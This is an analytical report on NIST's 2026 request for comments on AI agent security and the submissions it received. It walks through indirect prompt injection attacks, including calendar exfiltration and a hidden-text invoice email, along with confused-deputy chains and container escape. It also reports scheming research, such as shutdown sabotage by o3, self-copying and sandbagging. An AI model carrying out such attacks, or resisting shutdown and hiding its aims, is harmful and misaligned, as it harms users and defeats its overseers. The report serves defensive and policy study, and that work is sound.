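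A coding agent that can change a live repository, the shared store of code behind software already in use, clearly qualifies, and all three categories of risk apply to it. An attacker could hide an instruction in a bug report. A backdoor in the model could make the agent insert a weakness whenever a certain phrase appears. Even without an attacker, the agent might delete a failing test so it can report that every test passes. The question about undoing actions also applies. A repository keeps its old versions, so restoring the code may take minutes, but this does not recover customer data that the faulty code has deleted. If the same agent worked only on a temporary copy that its operator later threw away, its changes would hardly count as persistent. Whether an agent is in scope therefore depends on how someone deploys it, even if the model is the same.

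CAISI did not want comments on agents that do harm because their users direct them to, such as an agent that breaks into a hospital's network on a criminal's instructions. NIST had already begun guidance for developers on this kind of misuse in AI 800-1. But the exclusion stops making sense when the target is also an agent. If a criminal uses one agent to write injections against the agent that schedules the hospital's appointments, that is an attack on an agent system, which was the main subject of the request. The same is true if the criminal hijacks the hospital's agent and turns it against a third party.

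The hardest of these cases is an agent that enters an outside system without being told to. Suppose an operator asks for market figures, and the agent finds them behind a login page, guesses the password and copies them. No attacker has interfered, and the operator never wanted a break-in. "Misuse" normally implies a person who misuses something, so the exclusion for cyberattacks probably doesn't apply. The category of uncompromised models does seem to apply, because the agent has breached confidentiality.

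But CAISI never specified whose confidentiality it meant. A security officer answering the notice could easily have considered only dangers to her own firm's agents and data, and assumed that damage to other people's computers belonged to the excluded subject. NIST, NSA and CISA removed most of this doubt in October 2026 when they defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent, undirected by its operator or an adversary, takes significant actions that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. This definition depends on the operator's limits rather than on confidentiality, integrity or availability, so it could also cover the agent that worked out the salaries.

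### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February, with 20 days left for comments, CAISI launched a broader programme. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives it three pillars: industry-led technical standards and US leadership in international standards bodies; open-source protocols maintained by a community of developers; and research on the security and identity of agents. A protocol here is an agreed format for messages between agents and tools, or between agents. NIST fears that without common formats, agents from different companies will not work together and fewer people will use them.

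NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the work under each pillar. For standards, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can use. For protocols, it tries to find and reduce barriers to agents working together, while the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects. The research includes ways for agents to prove their identity, as well as security tests whose results could help both protocol developers and consumers comparing products.

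NIST named three ways for people to influence the initiative: the January request, comments on the identity concept paper, due on 2 April, and listening sessions from April onwards about what keeps particular sectors from adopting AI. In January, CAISI had said only that responses to the request might inform its evaluations, guidelines and other work on agent security, and the notice contains nothing about making agents work together. Anyone who replied before the launch did so without knowing about the initiative. NIST had also chosen the three pillars before the comment period ended, so the comments could affect the work under each pillar more than the overall plan.

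*Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), from FDD, a Washington national security institute, treats the initiative largely as competition with China. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI had all released models suited to agents in the preceding month, and FDD thinks Chinese organisations often dominate the international bodies in which NIST wants to promote American standards. NIST's announcement does not name China, but it refers to "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". FDD also wanted NIST to sort agents into tiers of risk to give everyone involved a common language for deployment standards. CAISI had asked how risks vary between systems but had not proposed such tiers.

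The law firm Pillsbury (2026), which offered to help clients write their comments, advised banks and other regulated companies to take part early. It pointed out that the resulting guidance may influence purchasing requirements and what bank supervisors expect.

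## What commenters said about threats, March 2026

More than 930 organisations and individuals submitted comments, according to the docket figure in Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) count "over 80 substantive comments" but do not explain what makes a comment substantive. The highest document number on their list is 535, so NIST may not have posted every comment it received.

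### Who wrote to NIST

Wallsten and Oh Lam name about 70 filers. Roughly 40 are companies, including OpenAI, Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin and the audience measurement firm Nielsen. About a dozen are trade associations. Only four are university groups, and only one filer, the California Privacy Protection Agency, is an American regulator. The list leaves out the Future of Life Institute and Apollo Research, two filers concerned with losing control of AI, so it omits much of one side of the main dispute about threats.

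Counting letters is a poor way to measure opinion here. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each sent a comment and also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that sent its own. By contrast, *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information* (Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues, 2026) is a single letter for the Computing Research Association, which represents more than 270 research organisations.

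Many filers also had something to sell. Taylor (2026), whose company TrustMyBot develops certification for agents that do business, argues in *Docket NIST-2025-0035* that the discussion lacks a "behavioral trust layer" for judging whether an agent is fit to do so. Okta, which sells login systems, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities", and Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several filers on identity were promoting their own designs. These filers may be right, and they often know the problem better than anyone else. But a company tends to give the highest rank to the danger its product addresses, and people who think agents are already safe enough had no obligation to comment.

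### Why agents differ from ordinary software

NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents present new threats. The software trade group BSA said the threats are new because agents take real actions without supervision, switch between tools, keep information over time, and can respond differently to the same input.

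*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest technical account. It is the response from Perplexity, which sells a web browser with a built-in agent. The paper begins with the fact that computers have kept programs and data in the same memory since the 1940s. Many classic attacks work by getting the machine to run data as if it were a program, and each new kind of computing has needed its own way of keeping the two apart. On a desktop computer, the owner trusts the installed programs and guards against data from the internet. On a phone, the apps themselves may come from strangers, so the system confines each one and makes it ask for permissions.

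Li and colleagues argue that language models may be the worst case so far. The prompt acts as a program, and it grows as the agent works, so nobody can inspect all of it before it runs.

Agents are also harder to secure because their output varies. With conventional software, an engineer can often list the states a program may reach and prove that some are impossible, which is harder to do with agents. In *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Computing Research Association's response, Mackoul (2026) adds that the adaptability that makes agents useful also makes them harder to debug.

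Each additional step multiplies the number of action sequences available to an agent. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps can produce 5^10, or nearly 10 million, sequences of tool calls. With ten tools, it can produce 10 billion. Most of these sequences are pointless, but no tester can try them all to find the harmful ones.

Another threat comes from the authority that users delegate to agents. Operating systems give people enough access to do serious damage. Li and colleagues explain that this has been tolerable because most users mean well, audits and punishment deter many who don't, and people work fairly slowly. An agent gets the same access but works at machine speed. It also arguably can't be deterred in the same way, since nobody can dismiss or prosecute it. According to *Agent Security RFI*, a submission from the think tank Center for a New American Security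 (CNAS), organisations must now trust a system's judgment as well as its execution.

An attack can persist in an agent's memory after the agent has processed the message that carried it. Anthropic describes an agent that saves a false claim while summarising a document and then treats it as true. When the agent later acts on the claim, any filter has already cleared the original document, and the action looks routine. Anthropic adds that the same problem can arise without an attacker, when an agent saves its own mistaken inference.

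Some of the threats were not new. Li and colleagues cited a flaw in the personal assistant OpenClaw that let an attacker take over the user's computer after a single click, without any decision by the language model. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, considered the most pressing threat to be that people commonly give agents their own credentials for company systems. It based this on its members' observations in finance, healthcare and government contracting, though this is also the problem its standards exist to solve.

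### Indirect prompt injection

Wallsten and Oh Lam call indirect prompt injection the "consensus #1 threat" in the filings. Li and colleagues give the example of a web page that makes a browsing agent read the user's Google Calendar and send the entries to an attacker. The attack could go as follows:

1. The user, who is logged in to Google, asks the agent to summarise a web page.
2. The agent loads the page, and the scaffold adds its text to the model's input. The text includes a hidden request for next month's calendar entries.
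3. The model outputs a call to open the calendar. The scaffold runs the call with the user's login and adds the entries to the same input.
4. The model outputs a request for a page on the attacker's server, with the entries written into the address. The agent then gives the user an accurate summary of the original page.

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading another site's data. Li and colleagues note that this policy leaves the movement of information between sites mostly to people, on the assumption that they can judge the risk. Here the agent moves the information, and the browser doesn't block it because the hostile page never reads the calendar itself.

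The Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls prompt injection "currently unsolved". Its four main concerns are rogue action, disclosure of sensitive data, attacks on a model's integrity, and unsafe configuration. According to the Forum, prompt injection is the main cause of rogue action, makes disclosure more likely, and does more damage when the configuration is poor. The concern about integrity is the only one not closely tied to prompt injection, since it deals mainly with data poisoning and backdoors. The Forum cites research showing that backdoor triggers may still work with slight variations. This makes accidental triggering more likely, but it may also help testers, who don't need to guess the exact string.

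Attackers can reach an agent through its tools as well as through web pages and emails. Anthropic warns about tools that run on another company's servers. The operator can change what such a tool does after the user has approved it, and the tool's output goes straight into the model's input. A compromised tool can therefore run harmful code and inject instructions at the same time. A tool installed on the user's own machine is safer in this respect because it stays at a version that someone can inspect.

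### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. In his example, a compiler (a program that translates other programs) had permission to write to a computer's billing records. A user without that permission told it to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

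The agent that opened the calendar is also a confused deputy. Li and colleagues are more concerned about systems in which one agent instructs another that has more privileges. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm hears about the white paragraph and splits her assistant into two agents. One reads mail but cannot make payments. The other makes payments, never opens mail, and accepts requests only from the mail agent.

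An attacker emails an invoice with a new account number. The mail agent cannot move money, so it sends the payment agent a request with the new number. The payment agent confirms that the request came from the mail agent and pays. Both agents have stayed within their permissions, but the attacker has caused a payment that neither the attacker nor the mail agent had the authority to make. Dividing the tools between the agents does little to prevent this because the payment agent checks who sent the request but not where the account number came from.

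Dividing work among agents may even make the attack more likely to succeed. Anthropic expects an agent to trust text from one of its sub-agents more than the same text from a web page, which would make it more likely to follow a hostile instruction that a sub-agent passes along. Anthropic also lists questions that companies in regulated industries are asking and that have no general answer yet, including which of agent A's permissions agent B should have when A gives it a task, and whether B should pass on A's credentials if it then calls agent C. Li and colleagues note that it is hard to tell after an attack which component was responsible.

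Anthropic also sees a benefit in using several agents, because one agent can read untrusted material in isolation, which limits what a successful attack can reach. Whether this works depends on what the isolated agent is allowed to send to the others.

### Cascading failures

Li and colleagues describe a failure that can happen without an attacker. An agent in charge of a large task splits it among several others. If one fails, the agents that depend on it stall or produce errors, and some keep retrying, which adds load to the computers they share. Suppose an agent calls a second agent, which calls a third, which calls a payment service, and each makes up to three attempts. If the service is down, one request from the user can lead to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to it.

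False information can spread in a similar way. An agent writes a wrong account number into a shared file, a second agent copies it into a payment schedule, and a third reports that the schedule matches the file. Their agreement looks like confirmation, but all three depend on the same error. Anthropic calls this "false consensus" and points out that agents exchange messages in ordinary language, which is harder for software to check than a fixed format. *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association*, from a technology trade group, adds that agents may misread one another.

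In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Mallah (2026) thinks that when many agents run on the same model, the total risk could be orders of magnitude larger than the risk per agent. This is true of the worst case but not necessarily of the average. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of being compromised by a new attack. If the chances are independent, about ten agents will be compromised, and the chance that all of them will be is practically zero. If the attack works on either every agent or none, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will be compromised. Real agents would be somewhere in between, because their scaffolds and permissions differ.

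In their letters, Li and colleagues, Anthropic and the Forum base their case for cascades mostly on how the systems are built. They do not report how often cascades happen.

### Misaligned agents or outside attackers

Mallah and Apollo Research asked NIST to consider the danger that an agent might pursue goals its developers and users never gave it, and hide this from them. AI safety researchers call this scheming, and it would not require an attacker or an accident.

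Mallah mainly argues that an agent could become an insider threat. A company's defences are designed to detect people without permission, but an agent already has permission. It could collect data and credentials through many small steps, each of them allowed. An agent must understand how a complicated organisation works to be useful there, and Mallah argues that the same ability would let it understand how the organisation monitors it. He also warns that people lose the skill to do a job once agents have done it for long enough. A company may then have the authority to shut its agents down but be unable to do without them.

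Mallah's evidence comes mostly from experiments. In tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Other models have copied themselves to avoid being replaced, or deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. Mallah treats these results as a minimum for what future systems will do.

This seems too strong as a forecast. The 79 runs show that a leading model could do this under certain conditions, but they give little idea of how often deployed agents do. It is also hard to tell from the outcome alone whether o3 was protecting itself or had just learned to finish tasks despite obstacles, though the difference may not matter much to someone trying to shut it down.

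Apollo Research's *NIST RFI* (2026) is more cautious, describing threats that could "potentially" lead to loss of control. Apollo singles out agents used in defence, critical infrastructure and AI research because these combine high capability with broad permissions. It is especially concerned about agents that AI companies use internally to automate their own research. It also asks for research on evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested) and for more time and access for outside evaluators. Apollo is itself an outside evaluator, so it has an interest here, as the identity companies do.

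Most of the companies and trade groups began with outside attackers and access rights. The Forum's "rogue action" sounds like Mallah's insider, but in its letter the Forum lists prompt injection as a core driver. The Better Identity Coalition wants any discussion of agent security to begin with identity and with telling people, authorised agents and malicious bots apart, according to the summary in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. The case for this emphasis is fairly strong, because criminals have an obvious motive, testers can reproduce an injection, and a limit on access works whatever the reason for an agent's behaviour.

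However, the companies also had little evidence from real attacks. Besides the competitions and other tests, they could cite a few recorded flaws, such as those in OpenClaw. Anthropic acknowledged that its list of threats came from research and red-teaming rather than observed incidents, and that most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware. It expected this to change as agents gained access to more valuable things. In March 2026, both sides were mostly using laboratory results to predict a future danger.

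Anthropic does not fit neatly on either side. Its letter describes harm from uncompromised agents as "the central case" for systems that act in the world, but its examples involve no hidden goals. In one, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In another, a user asks for the deletion of "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning only the messages that fit both descriptions. The agent deletes everything that fits either. If there were 400 messages from that month and 50 from that person, with 5 in common, the user would lose 445 messages instead of 5. (Read literally, the request supports the agent.)

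As with the agent that worked out the salaries, nobody attacked these agents, and they were trying to do what the user had asked. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) goes further than Anthropic, calling NIST's focus on security "dangerously incomplete" and arguing that an agent with no technical flaw can still do catastrophic harm. Its evidence is court rulings, insurers' exclusions and state laws, which show that courts, insurers and legislators are concerned but not how often the harm occurs. The Box Commons builds a credentialing system for agents.

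Mallah and CCIA disagree about the lessons of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026. Mallah reports that its agents invented a religion, hired people and created malware, none of which their designers had intended. He concludes that individually harmless agents can be dangerous as a group, and that checking each one separately would miss this. CCIA thinks such accounts overstate what the agents can do, because the agents were only reproducing patterns from their training data. It thinks the real lesson is about conventional security, since the site left access keys exposed and gave people write access they shouldn't have had.

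CCIA's objection is a good reply to anyone who saw consciousness in Moltbook, but malware works just as well if the agent that wrote it was only reproducing patterns. Moltbook's security flaws are a bigger problem for Mallah's argument, because if outsiders could write to the site, people may have produced some of what looked like spontaneous behaviour by agents.

The dispute matters more for testing than for access controls. Mallah supports least privilege as firmly as any company does, and a payment limit stops both hijacked and scheming agents. But a standard hijacking test would not detect an agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so Mallah wants agents to be observed covertly for long periods under realistic conditions. That would cost much more and be hard to justify to a company that doubts the danger exists.

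The government later accepted at least part of this concern. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers "control incidents", which can occur without an attacker. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, which is close to the internal use that Apollo had emphasised.

### Does fear of attacks slow adoption?

The notice suggested that security problems may hold back the use of agents, and Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) quotes the suggestion. Riggs and colleagues report that commenters widely agreed with it. This agreement is weak evidence, because CAISI had supplied the idea and people who worry about security were the most likely to respond. Question 1(c), on adoption, was also not a priority question, and Wallsten and Oh Lam's index lists it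 by number for only nine filings, though others answered the whole group of questions on threats.

Anthropic wrote that large companies and regulated industries want security guarantees before they use agents for sensitive work, but have no standard way to measure threats such as prompt injection. It gave no figures for projects that customers had delayed or cancelled. Its one concrete example was of slowing its own release, rather than of customers staying away. Because the open web is so hostile, it first released its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, to only about a thousand subscribers and built further safeguards before offering it to all paying users.

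CCIA also names the lack of standard tests as a significant barrier, but it thinks the main one is old computer systems that agents cannot safely connect to. That barrier is partly about security and partly about the cost of replacing old software. Unreliability may be another barrier. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the Princeton researchers argue that critical infrastructure needs agents that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, a level today's agents don't reach. A company might reject an agent that fails one task in fifty even if it isn't worried about attackers.

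The numbers commenters did give were about benefits. The Consumer Technology Association mentioned $450 billion to $650 billion in annual revenue by 2030, and Anthropic cited internal research showing that its staff were two to three times as productive as a year earlier. These figures may show what would be lost if adoption were slow, but they don't show that security is the reason for slow adoption.

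The OpenID Foundation's members, however, report that employees in banks and hospitals are giving agents their own passwords. If so, fear of attacks is not stopping those employees. CNAS says adoption may stall through excessive caution, or continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a correction. A survey asking companies which agent projects they had postponed, and why, could help show which is happening.

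## Proposed controls: the model, the surrounding software and human approval

Security controls for an agent can make a hijack less likely, as training the model to ignore hostile text does, or limit what a hijacked agent can do, as a daily payment limit does. If the bookkeeper's assistant can pay out at most $1,000 a day and she checks the bank statement every Friday, a hijack can cost her firm at most $7,000 before she has a chance to notice, no matter how clever the email is. She can't calculate a maximum loss like this from an attack success rate, because a new attack can suddenly change the rate.

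Anthropic wrote in its comment that companies often check how well a model resists injection without checking how much damage a successful injection could do. A successful injection does little harm when the model runs in a closed environment with a few narrow tools, but it can be disastrous when the model has broad access to files and a store of passwords. Anthropic sells models, and this argument shifts some responsibility to the companies that deploy them. But Anthropic also conceded that no model will ever be perfectly robust.

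CAISI's three levels of control (model, agent system and human oversight) overlap. For example, NIST listed network permissions under human oversight, although a person may set them only once, after which software enforces them.

An example email can show what each level contributes. It arrives at the bookkeeper's firm as a $480 invoice from the printing company. A line in black type announces a change of bank and gives a new account number. Below it, in white text on a white background, is a command to forward the last ten messages from the bank to an outside address. The attacker wrote both, but only the white text is an instruction to the assistant. The black line is a false statement of fact, which is harder to stop.

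### Filters and training

The scaffold can check the email before the model receives it. Li and colleagues describe detectors that look for signs of an attack, such as statistically unusual text. Some companies have trained separate models to do this. A detector would have a fair chance of catching the white paragraph but would probably miss the black line, because honest suppliers also change banks.

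Hostile messages are rare, so even an accurate detector may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the firm receives 2,000 emails a month and one is hostile. If the detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it will raise about 21 alarms a month, 20 of them false. If the scaffold discards every flagged message, the firm loses 20 real emails a month, perhaps including invoices. If the bookkeeper has to review each one instead, she will soon learn that the alarms are nearly always wrong. The checks also take time and computing power, and an agent that reads something new at every step must run them at every step.

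Other methods leave the email in place but change how it appears in the model's input. In spotlighting, the scaffold marks outside text, for instance with a special character between words, so the model can more easily tell it apart from the user's request. In sandwiching, the scaffold repeats the user's request after the outside text.

The main defence inside the model is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by who gave them. Developers train the model on conflicting instructions and reward it for following the higher-ranked ones. The developer's instructions usually rank above the user's, and both rank above anything in a web page or email. A model with this training would usually ignore the white paragraph, which came from a stranger and has nothing to do with paying invoices.

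The hierarchy helps much less with the black line. The bookkeeper asked the assistant to pay this week's invoices, and an invoice is the normal place to find the account number. A model that obeyed her perfectly and took no orders from the email could still send $480 to the attacker. Training may also help by teaching the model to treat a sudden change of bank as suspicious, but that depends on its judgment of the facts rather than on the ranking of instructions.

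Even for real instructions, the ranking is only something the model has learned. Li and colleagues give two reasons it can fail. Language models tend to give more weight to recent text, and the stranger's email often comes last in an agent's input. Developers also train models to be helpful and follow the latest request, which can work against the ranking.

Research on the hierarchy has found that tone and structure can influence a model more than rank does. Newer models generally follow the ranking better, but most of the tests use conflicts that hardly matter for security, such as whether to write in capital letters or how long an answer should be, so a model might pass all of them and still forward the bank's messages.

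One proposed improvement changes how the model represents text internally. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Wu and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues cite, trained separate embeddings for developer instructions, user instructions, outside data and the model's own output. Each piece of the email would then be marked with its origin, so the model would not rely on a label at the start of the passage. This should make the ranking easier to learn, though the model still has to learn it.

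Li and colleagues describe filters and the instruction hierarchy as active research areas with early use in products, and consider neither reliable on its own. Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies a defence and writes an attack to get around it, have defeated many defences at this level. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that commenters explicitly rejected treating the expectation that a model will refuse as a control.

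Models have become much harder to hijack since March, so the case for training them to resist hijacking is stronger than when the comments arrived. But the case for relying on training alone is still weak, because repeated attempts sometimes succeeded even against GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic's added safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 made repeated attacks succeed less often but did not come close to stopping them.

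Controls at this level also make the model somewhat less useful. A model that is less likely to follow instructions in email is more likely to ignore a supplier's harmless request to quote the invoice number. The comments from Anthropic and from Li and colleagues do not include measurements of how often this happens.

### Permissions and fixed rules

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the combination that commenters recommended most often was least privilege, isolation and controls that operate while the agent runs. They name Booz Allen, Autodesk, Palo Alto Networks, Red Hat and Splunk among its supporters. None of these ideas is new, and Riggs and colleagues report widespread agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

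Least privilege can limit what an agent does with a tool as well as which tools it has. Anthropic notes that an agent that needs to read email may not need to read all of it, and one that makes payments may need to pay only certain recipients. If the bookkeeper lets the mail tool read only the invoice folder and write only to listed suppliers, the agent can't read the bank's messages or send anything to the attacker's address, even if the white paragraph fools the model.

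Anthropic reports that the protocols connecting agents to tools support such narrow permissions unevenly. An agent built for one job is also much easier to restrict than a general assistant, which needs broad access. Where permissions remain broad, other controls have to provide the missing protection.

Instructing the model to "never pay unknown accounts" would also not be enough to enforce the permissions, because an attacker may persuade the model to ignore the instruction. Li and colleagues therefore want at least one layer of deterministic enforcement, meaning ordinary software outside the model that applies the same rules whatever the model outputs. Their examples include lists of allowed tools, limits on how often an agent can move money or delete files, and checks on the format of each tool call.

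When the model outputs a payment, the bookkeeper's scaffold could run these checks:

1. Is the receiving account on her approved list?
2. Would the payment take the day's total above $1,000?
3. Has the firm already paid an invoice with this number?

The $480 payment to the attacker's new account fails the first check, so no money is sent. This is the first control that reliably stops the black line, and it works without having to detect that the line is false.

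The list makes the assistant less convenient. If the printing company really has changed banks, the assistant can't pay it until the bookkeeper has updated the list, preferably after phoning the company on a number she already had. The same goes for every new supplier. A firm with twenty regular suppliers would hardly notice, but one that pays hundreds of new freelancers a year might decide that the list defeats the purpose of having an assistant.

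The rules also let through any harmful action that satisfies them. A dishonest supplier on the list could invoice $900 for work it never did, and the payment would pass all three checks. Someone who broke into a listed supplier's mailbox could ask for confidential messages and receive them at an approved address. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants to combine fixed rules with defences that can reason about the situation. For example, a model might detect that the printing company has never charged more than $500 before.

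Fixed rules work only if every action is checked against them, which computer scientists call complete mediation. Li and colleagues trace this requirement to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that also set out least privilege. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant can run commands on her computer, where her browser is logged in to the bank. A hijacked assistant might then make the transfer through the bank's website instead of the payment tool, and the three checks would never run.

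Writing good rules for a whole company is harder than writing three for one mailbox. Li and colleagues warn that very detailed permissions lead to complex policies that are hard to check and maintain. They suggest starting from role-based access control, which assigns each person or agent a role, such as "accounts clerk", that carries a set of permissions. (How an agent should prove that it holds a role, and who may assign one, is a separate problem.) They would also limit total risk, because an agent can do harm through many small steps that are each allowed.

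The Foundation for American Innovation (2026), a think tank, similarly asked CAISI in its comment to explore "risk-budget mechanisms" that limit an agent's cumulative exposure over a long task. The $1,000 daily limit is a simple risk budget. A budget for confidential information would be harder to write, since there is no agreed dollar value for the leak of, for example, one person's salary.

Li and colleagues consider deterministic enforcement and human confirmation the most mature layer, and report that products already use both widely. Common software for building agents is less mature. It usually offers lists of allowed tools and some filtering but lacks a complete way to separate the privileges of several agents.

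Test results support the emphasis on an agent's surroundings, although they don't isolate the effect of any single rule. Opus 4.6 resisted repeated attacks far better in a restricted coding environment than in a graphical interface. In *MemHarmBench*, the choice of scaffold mattered much more than the choice of model, but the scaffolds differed in many ways and the test included only two models.

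### Making the plan before reading the mail

A more ambitious design tries to stop outside text from influencing which actions the agent takes. Li and colleagues describe CaMeL, a research system from 2025 that divides the work between two language models. With the bookkeeper's request, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A privileged model sees only her request. It writes a short program: find this week's invoices, read the supplier, amount and account number from each, make the payment and write to the supplier.
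2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and fills in the values.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, the software checks whether the values may be used for it. An account number from an email may not decide where money goes.

The white paragraph has no effect on the plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the email and included no step for forwarding messages. The black line does put a wrong account number into the program, and only the check on where values came from stops it. Hayum and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, saying that an agent can follow a safe sequence of actions and still do harm if an attacker controls the data passed from one action to the next.

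The split between the two models resembles the firm's earlier attempt to have one agent read mail and another make payments. That attempt failed because the payment agent checked only who had sent the request. CaMeL also tracks where the account number came from.

This protection works only if someone can turn the request into a plan in advance. That is possible for "Pay this week's invoices" but not for "Deal with my mail while I'm away", because the right actions depend on what the mail contains. Li and colleagues say that specifying every legitimate course of action for such open requests is an unsolved problem. They give no figures for how many everyday tasks a design like CaMeL can still complete, which a company would need to know before buying one.

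### Containers and virtual machines

Some agents write and run their own programs, which a list of approved payments does little to control. The usual control is a sandbox, a closed environment where a program can run freely without affecting anything outside. Companies commonly build one from containers or virtual machines. The choice depends on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which programs go through whenever they need memory, a file or a network connection.

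A container gives a program its own view of the files and processes on a computer, but it shares the computer's kernel with all the other containers. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer and has its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs several virtual machines on the same hardware and keeps them apart.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, urged NIST to favour virtual machines, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. Cognition's *The Cost of Building Cloud Agents* (2026) explains why. Agents generate code, run arbitrary commands and probe their environment in unpredictable ways. Containers on the same machine share a kernel, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw can escape its container and reach the files, passwords and network connections of all the others. Virtual machines give each session its own kernel, so the same flaw would compromise only that session.

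The argument is sound, but Cognition overstates the result when it writes that there is "no path" from one of its sessions to another. A hypervisor is also software and can have flaws, though it gives an attacker less to exploit than a full kernel does, which is the usual reason for trusting it more. Cognition gives no figures for how often agents have escaped from containers.

Virtual machines can take a lot of engineering work to run in large numbers. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) reports that the company spent more than a year developing the hypervisor for its small virtual machines. The software that manages thousands of them took more than nine additional months of dedicated engineering. It has to predict demand and keep machines ready so that users don't have to wait. One large data company that Cognition spoke to gave up on building such a system because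 the work overwhelmed its staff.

Cognition sells a finished system, and its articles are meant to persuade companies to buy it. Isolation was a large expense, but the ability to suspend a session for days while the agent waits for a colleague's review took longer to build than any other part of its infrastructure. A company that needs a few isolated agents can rent ordinary virtual machines from a cloud provider. Stripe, the payments company that Cognition mentions as a successful builder, already had complete development environments on rented machines before it added agents.

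The case for virtual machines is strongest where agents run code for many customers on the same hardware. The bookkeeper would gain almost nothing from one, because her mailbox and bank are outside the sandbox and the assistant reaches them through tools she deliberately gave it. It could still forward the bank's messages from inside a perfectly sealed virtual machine.

Restricting the network helps the bookkeeper more. Anthropic singles out outgoing connections because stolen data has to leave through them. If the assistant can connect only to the mail server and the bank, an attacker can't make it send secrets to another website by including them in a web address. The assistant also can't fetch an invoice from a supplier's website, so she has to download it herself. Anthropic reports that it sets this boundary differently across its own products. A tight boundary lets an agent work with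 fewer interruptions because the user has to approve fewer individual actions.

In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly urged organisations to use sandboxes, human oversight and tight access controls for agents (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

### Approval by a person

A person can stop an action that every other control has let through. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that several companies that answered the notice, including ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta, wanted human approval to depend on the stakes. Docusign gave the example of a $1 million contract renewal that goes ahead without a checkpoint. Hayum and colleagues would require explicit approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

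Asking the user to approve every action is not a workable alternative. If an agent takes 300 actions in a session and the user spends ten seconds on each, approval alone takes 50 minutes. As Anthropic puts it, the person might as well do the task directly. In practice, most people would probably get used to clicking "approve" without checking the action. Anthropic calls this consent fatigue, and Li and colleagues describe the same problem.

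If the bookkeeper had to approve only payments over $500, she would avoid most of the prompts, but the false invoice for $480 would be paid without her approval. An attacker who knows or guesses the threshold can stay below it, so the amount is a poor measure of risk by itself. Also requiring her approval for payments to any account the firm has never paid before would flag the false invoice, and would add one prompt for each new or changed account.

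The wording of the prompt also matters. "Pay the printing company $480?" looks like every other week's invoice, but a prompt that shows the new account number beside the old one gives her a reason to stop. The scaffold should build this prompt from the payment call itself rather than let the model write it, because a hijacked model can describe the payment as routine. Attackers in the Gray Swan competition similarly made agents hide what they had done.

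Anthropic proposes that users shift some of their attention to the start of a task. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that reads the code without changing anything and then presents a plan. If the plan is short enough to read, the user can correct the whole approach at once. This works well against misunderstandings but less well against injection, because the agent may encounter hostile text after the user has approved the plan. Only a rule outside the model can then hold the agent to that plan.

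Anthropic also trains its models to ask for clarification when they are uncertain. On the most complex tasks, Claude does so on 16.4% of its turns, more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model is at least partly aware of its own uncertainty, but says it may not always stop at the right moments. This control is especially weak after a successful injection, because a model that has accepted the false bank details is not uncertain about them and so has no reason to ask.

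Anthropic's data on Claude Code show that experienced users let the agent act without individual approval roughly twice as often as new users, but also interrupt it more often while it works. Anthropic concludes that oversight changes form with experience rather than decreasing, and recommends making agents easy to follow and to interrupt.

That reading is plausible for programming, where a user can watch the work and reverse most mistakes. But the figures do not include how many harmful actions either group caught, so we can't tell from them whether the experienced users were safer. Users also have little chance to interrupt a bank transfer that takes a second.

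Li and colleagues suggest letting users set a level of risk above which the agent must ask for approval, or having the agent learn from earlier approvals when to ask. Both would reduce the number of prompts, but both rely on an estimate of risk, which an attacker will try to influence. An agent that learned from months of approved invoices might treat all of the printing company's invoices as safe. Li and colleagues present both ideas as directions for research, whereas simple confirmation prompts are already common.

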